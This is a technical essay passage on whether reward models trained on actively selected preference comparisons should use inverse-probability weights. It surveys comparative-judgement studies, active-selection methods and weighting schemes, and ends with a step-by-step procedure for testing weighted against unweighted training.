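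Bramley and Vitello later tested the effect on 150 pieces of writing from a 2014 exam for English pupils, as *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking* describes. Separate sets of examiners did the adaptive and random pairing studies. The adaptive study had a reported reliability of 0.97. Examiners also compared every essay in a subset with every other one, so that Bramley and Vitello could measure how far adaptivity had stretched the scale. Correcting for the stretch reduced the reliability to 0.84, which means that error accounted for 16% of the variation instead of 3%.

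Random pairing had a reliability of 0.72. The remaining difference could be a real benefit of adaptive pairing, but the two studies also used different examiners. The scores from random pairing correlated slightly better with other measures of the pupils, so the adaptive scores were no more valid, despite their much higher reported reliability.

Examiners use the reliability figure to decide when they have made enough comparisons, so an inflated figure can lead them to stop too soon. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024) warns that adaptive pairing can greatly increase the bias in the scores, which may also change the order of the essays, and that existing penalties on extreme scores do not solve the problem. One provider, Digital Assess, made its pairing less adaptive because of concern about inflated figures. No More Marking, the largest platform for comparative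 judgement, stopped investigating its own adaptive scheme.

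## Should a reward model trained on actively chosen comparisons be weighted?

Chatbot Arena's developers weight each vote by the inverse of the probability that its pair of models would appear. Most researchers who actively choose comparisons to train reward models pick the pairs that look most informative and minimise the ordinary, unweighted Bradley-Terry loss. A brief search of recent preprints found no study that trains the same reward model on the same actively chosen comparisons with and without inverse-probability weights, though one may exist, so the evidence is indirect. For now, the sensible default is to train without weights but record the selection probabilities, so that a developer can test whether weights help.

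### How current methods choose pairs

Shen and colleagues treat the last layer of a reward model as a logistic regression. Let $\Phi_1$ and $\Phi_2$ be the last-layer features of two responses, and $p$ the predicted probability that people prefer the first. Labelling this pair adds

$$p(1-p)\,(\Phi_1-\Phi_2)(\Phi_1-\Phi_2)^{\top}$$

to the Fisher information matrix, which measures how precisely the labels determine the last layer's parameters. Their preferred rule, D-optimal design, looks for the batch of pairs that gives this matrix the largest determinant.

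Suppose there are two features, and the batch already contains an evenly matched pair whose responses differ by 1 in the first feature only. Adding another such pair leaves the determinant at zero. Adding a pair that differs by 1 in the second feature raises it to about $0.25 \times 0.105 = 0.026$, even if the model already gives one response an 88% chance of being preferred. The rule therefore favours evenly matched pairs, but also pairs that differ in ways the batch does not yet cover.

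Finding the best batch exactly would take too long, so Shen and colleagues give every candidate pair a weight of 1, calculate how sensitive the determinant is to each weight, and keep the pairs whose weights affect it most. They use these weights only to select pairs, and the training loss counts every selected comparison equally.

Their reward model is a small network with three hidden layers that takes fixed embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a prompt and a response) as input. They tested it on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, with responses from three language models. Two versions of D-optimal design ranked the responses better and more consistently than the other rules. However, the labels came from existing reward models, not people. A reward model's preferences can't be circular, so the experiment leaves out one of the main reasons weights might matter.

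Zhao and Jun want to predict which response people prefer in every pair, so they only need the sign of the gap between the two responses' scores. Their greedy rule subtracts the size of each estimated gap from its uncertainty (half the width of its confidence interval) and picks the pair with the largest result. The next table compares this rule with two common alternatives.

| Estimated score gap | Uncertainty | Uncertainty minus gap | Rule that would pick this pair |
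|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | ±1.5 | −0.5 | Widest interval |
| 0.3 | ±0.8 | 0.5 | Zhao and Jun's greedy rule |
| 0.05 | ±0.2 | 0.15 | Smallest gap (uncertainty sampling) |

The gap of 2.0 is very uncertain but almost certainly positive, so another label would not change the prediction. Skipping such comparisons can save a lot of labels. Suppose a learner must estimate ten gaps separately, nine of them equal to 1 and one equal to 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, Zhao and Jun's analysis implies that a widest-interval rule needs about nine times as many labels as the greedy rule.

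They tested the greedy rule on human preferences from Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset. A frozen language model, Gemma 2, turned the text into features, and they trained only a linear head (a weighted sum of those features) on the labels. Over 50 runs, the greedy rule gave higher accuracy on held-out pairs than random selection and four active rules. It also did better when the reward model chose the best of eight responses, although some confidence intervals for that test included zero. Like Shen and colleagues, they show the gains over random selection in graphs but don't state their size.

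### Why the assumption of a correct model matters

Zhao and Jun's proofs assume that some linear head gives the exact preference probability for every pair. If that assumption holds, the unweighted fit is consistent, and weights would mostly add variance.

The assumption is unlikely to hold exactly for real text, because frozen features can omit things that people care about and annotators disagree. The fitted head then depends on the mix of pairs, and near-ties influence it more than they would in a random sample. Even so, the greedy rule beat random selection on held-out pairs that it had not chosen. Any harm from the uneven mix must therefore have been smaller than the benefit of more informative labels, at least at the budgets tested. We can't tell whether weights would have improved the result further.

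Their other algorithm, which has stronger guarantees, ends by collecting a fresh label for every comparison it selected and fitting the head to the fresh labels alone. The proof requires this because its confidence bound holds only if selection doesn't depend on the labels used in the fit. Fresh labels should also prevent the kind of inflation that lucky early wins cause in adaptive comparative judgement. But they leave the mix of pairs unchanged, so they don't correct for a wrong model.

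### Other selection rules, and biased judges

Active Preference Optimization (Das and colleagues, 2025) uses the widest-interval rule. According to Shen and colleagues, Muldrew and colleagues (2024) combined a preference for evenly matched pairs with one for pairs with a large predicted gap. These preferences distort the mix of pairs in opposite directions.

*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers labels from a language model acting as a judge. Let $\delta(z)$ be the judge's preference probability on pair $z$ minus the human one, and $X(z)$ the difference between the two responses' features. The resulting bias in the fitted scores depends on the average of $\delta(z)X(z)$ over the pairs that the learner chose. The judge's errors may therefore bias the scores even if they balance out over the whole pool.

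For example, suppose one response in every pair is longer by one unit. The judge picks the longer response 10 percentage points more often than people do on coding prompts and 10 points less often on casual ones. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common, the average difference between the judge and people is zero. If 80% of the chosen pairs are about coding, the average is $0.8 \times 0.1 - 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.06$, and the reward model will overrate length.

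Importance weights would fix this example because they restore the equal mix, but they would not help if the judge's errors were already unbalanced in the pool. Du and colleagues therefore use some trusted human labels to estimate the judge's deviation together with the human scores, and choose pairs that help to tell the two apart. On Chatbot Arena data with 17 judges, this reduced a measure of the resulting policy's shortfall by 29.1% compared with a similar design that ignored the judge's deviation when choosing pairs. The figure does not measure the gain over random selection. They also show that errors in describing the judge's deviation can reverse the method's advantage.

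All of these rules normally select the top-scoring pairs, so they provide no useful selection probabilities for computing weights. Shen and colleagues mention a version that samples pairs in proportion to their effect on the determinant, which would provide these probabilities as long as every effect is positive.

### What other kinds of weights show

Researchers have used weights when training on preference data, but mostly for purposes other than correcting selection bias. The closest match is in recommender systems, where *A First Look at Selection Bias in Preference Elicitation for Recommendation* (2024) describes a loss that weights each rating by the inverse of the probability of observing it. However, that work uses ratings of single topics rather than comparisons.

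#### Weights learned from a target set

*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) learns a weight for each comparison. It starts with equal weights and trains a reward model. It then calculates how counting each training comparison slightly more would change the model's loss on a small target set, adjusts the weights accordingly, and repeats.

The main training set contained 155,577 comparisons from Arena, and one of the target sets covered science, mathematics and coding. Without weights, a reward model with 0.5 billion parameters had a loss of 0.663 on held-out comparisons in these subjects, hardly better than the 0.693 from predicting an even chance every time. Learned weights reduced the loss to 0.557. The geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the preferred responses rose from 0.515 to 0.573.

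The weighted model had an advantage here because its weights were learned partly from 6,796 target comparisons that the unweighted model never used. But the extra labels do not fully explain the result. Driss and colleagues compared ways to use a fixed number of target comparisons, including training on all of them, and the best was to keep 250 for learning the weights and train on the rest.

These weights differ from inverse selection probabilities in three ways:

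- They depend on the target set and not on how the learner chose the pairs. Two comparisons with the same chance of selection can get very different weights.
- They reflect the quality of the labels. After Driss and colleagues added comparisons from suspected bots, the learned weights on those comparisons fell. Inverse selection probabilities cannot do this, because a bad label gets the same weight as a good one on the same pair.
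- They can depend on which response won. If 60 of 100 people prefer A to B, halving the weight of the other 40 votes makes the preference look like 75%. An inverse selection probability is fixed before the label arrives, so it leaves the expected split unchanged.

The results from Driss and colleagues show that weights can still affect large reward models at the end of training. Weights learned with the smallest model also improved models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each trained for a single pass through the data. The results do not show that inverse selection probabilities would help. Driss and colleagues searched for the weights that most improved the target loss, so their gains are probably closer to an upper limit than to what a developer should expect from correcting for selection.

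#### Weights that follow the policy

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, address the problem of a changing policy. A reward model trained on responses from an initial language model, $\pi_1$, becomes less accurate as the policy moves away from it. To correct this without new labels, Ackermann and colleagues periodically retrain the reward model with the weights

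$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y\mid x)\,\pi_i(y'\mid x)}{\pi_1(y\mid x)\,\pi_1(y'\mid x)},$$

where $\pi_i$ is the current policy and $y$ and $y'$ are the two responses to prompt $x$.

These are true importance weights, but they correct for the change in policy and not for the way a learner chose the pairs.

Policy weights can become very large. If the current policy makes each token (a word or part of a word) of two 100-token responses 5% more likely, the weight is $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000. Ackermann and colleagues discuss flattening the weights by raising them to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 0.1 would reduce this weight to about 2.7. They report that, on a summarisation task and a chatbot task, their method produced more accurate reward models and better final policies than standard training. Their analysis assumes that no available reward model matches human preferences exactly, which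 is the case where weights should matter most.

#### Weights that favour hard examples

When a learner favours hard pairs, weighting by inverse selection probability gives those pairs less weight. In *Plug-and-Play Training Framework for Preference Optimization*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2024) instead give more weight to mathematical problems that the model often gets wrong. They train language models directly on pairs of right and wrong answers to these problems. On a test of 500 problems, the weights improved the score in eight of twelve combinations of model and training method, lowered it in two, and left it unchanged in two. The largest gain was ten problems.

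This is weak evidence that extra emphasis on hard pairs can be useful in itself. If so, removing it with importance weights could do harm. Ma and colleagues also multiply the score gap, rather than the loss, by the weight. With a weight of 2, a score gap of 1 predicts an 88% preference instead of 73%, so the weights change what the scores mean as well as how much each pair counts.

### Small heads and full fine-tuning

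Developers can train a small head on frozen features, as Zhao and Jun do, or fine-tune the whole language model. The small head may behave like the line fitted to a curve, where weights helped, and the fine-tuned model like the network that memorises its labels, where they did not. This also depends on the number of comparisons and the length of training.

A linear head with $d$ features can fit all the labels in a set of $2d$ comparisons about half the time, even if the labels are assigned by coin toss. With 2,000 features, that is 4,000 comparisons, and the head can usually fit more when the labels have a pattern. Even a small head with a modest labelling budget may therefore interpolate its training labels. It starts to resemble the line only when there are many more comparisons than features.

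A fully fine-tuned reward model with billions of parameters could memorise its comparisons, but developers often stop after one or a few passes over the data. In a single pass, giving a comparison a weight of 5 makes its training step roughly five times as large, and there are no later passes in which this effect could fade. Large weights can therefore change the trained model, and they can also make training unstable.

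No reward model, however large, can fit circular votes (A over B, B over C, C over A), so the weights still determine which vote the model fails to fit. Such cycles can occur only when the data include several comparisons among the same responses. With one pair per prompt, a large enough model can usually fit every vote.

| Training method | Most similar earlier case | Likely effect of weights |
|---|---|---|
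| Small head, many more comparisons than features | Line fitted to a curve | Useful if the features miss something important and the noise is small |
| Small head, few comparisons, no penalty on large parameters | Interpolating classifier | Fades if training continues long enough |
| Full fine-tuning, one or a few passes | Network stopped early | Lasting, but may consist mainly of extra variance |
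| Full fine-tuning, many passes | Network that memorises its labels | Small, except where votes conflict |

The last column contains predictions based on experiments with other kinds of data, not results for actively chosen comparisons. A penalty on large parameters would make the weights matter more in the second and fourth rows.

### Accuracy on the chosen pairs

Developers often judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it gives the preferred response the higher score. Accuracy on actively chosen pairs can differ greatly from accuracy on ordinary ones. Suppose 70% of the pairs in a pool are clear and 30% are close, but an active learner picks close pairs 80% of the time. The table shows two reward models, tested on pairs that neither was trained on.

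| | Accuracy on clear pairs | Accuracy on close pairs | Accuracy on the pool | Accuracy on chosen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 90% | 60% | 81% | 66% |
| Second model | 80% | 65% | 75.5% | 68% |

The chosen pairs make both models look less accurate than they are and reverse their ranking. A developer who relied on these pairs would keep the second model, although it makes more mistakes on ordinary pairs. Weighting clear pairs by 3.5 and close pairs by 0.375 restores the correct figures. A selection rule that favours large predicted gaps would usually make accuracy look too high.

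Accuracy on each new batch is also a poor measure of progress. If a learner always picks the pairs that its model rates as even, a well-calibrated model will be right about half the time on every batch, even if its accuracy on ordinary pairs rises from 60% to 80%.

### A procedure for finding out

Neither theory nor published experiments settle whether weights help, so a developer who wants to know has to test them. The following steps do this with modest extra effort.

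**1. The developer should set aside random test pairs before selection begins.** These pairs should come uniformly from the pool, or from whichever other distribution the scores should describe, and stay out of training. Suppose two reward models differ by 2 percentage points in accuracy, and exactly one of them is right on 10% of pairs. The difference reaches twice its standard error at about 1,000 test pairs. A smaller test set may be enough to detect a large failure but not to choose between two similar models. Active testing with LURE could reduce the number of labels needed, but a plain random sample also works for models that the developer has not trained yet.

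The developer should sample pairs from a distribution that spreads probability across many pairs, and record every probability. A softmax over the selection scores works, as long as the developer saves the probabilities before retraining changes them. If each round starts from a random set of candidates, as in the experiments by Shen and colleagues, the record should include that set.

Taking the top-scoring pair most of the time and a random one otherwise isn't enough, because weighted training then makes little use of the actively chosen labels. Suppose a learner labels 1,000 pairs from a pool of 10,000 this way, choosing at random a fifth of the time. LURE gives each top-scoring pair a weight of at most 0.1 and each of the others a weight between 4.6 and 5, so the 200 or so random pairs carry about 96% of the total weight.

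**3. Mixing in uniformly random pairs** can reveal mistakes on pairs where the reward model is confident, and it limits the weights. With a uniform share of 20%, no LURE weight exceeds 5. In the example with clear and close pairs, this share raises the effective sample size from 39% to 57% of the labels. Each pair's weight should use its total probability under the mixture.

**4. One version of the model should be trained with weights and one without, on the same labels.** Both should start from the same random seeds and use the same stopping rule, as in the comparisons by Driss and colleagues. The stopping rule needs its own small set of random pairs, because stopping at the best accuracy on actively chosen pairs would favour the wrong model. Several seeds are necessary to see whether the two versions differ more than two runs of the same version do. A third version that uses the square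 roots of the weights is easy to add because it needs no new labels.

**5. The developer should choose between the two models by testing them on the random pairs, and check where they differ.** If the weighted model is clearly better, the mix of pairs was probably distorting the scores, and the developer should look for features that the model lacks or groups of annotators who disagree. If it is worse, a few heavily weighted comparisons may be the cause, and drawing a larger share of pairs uniformly at random in the next round should help. If the two are about equally good, the unweighted model is safer, because its scores will usually depend less on which pairs the learner happened to draw.
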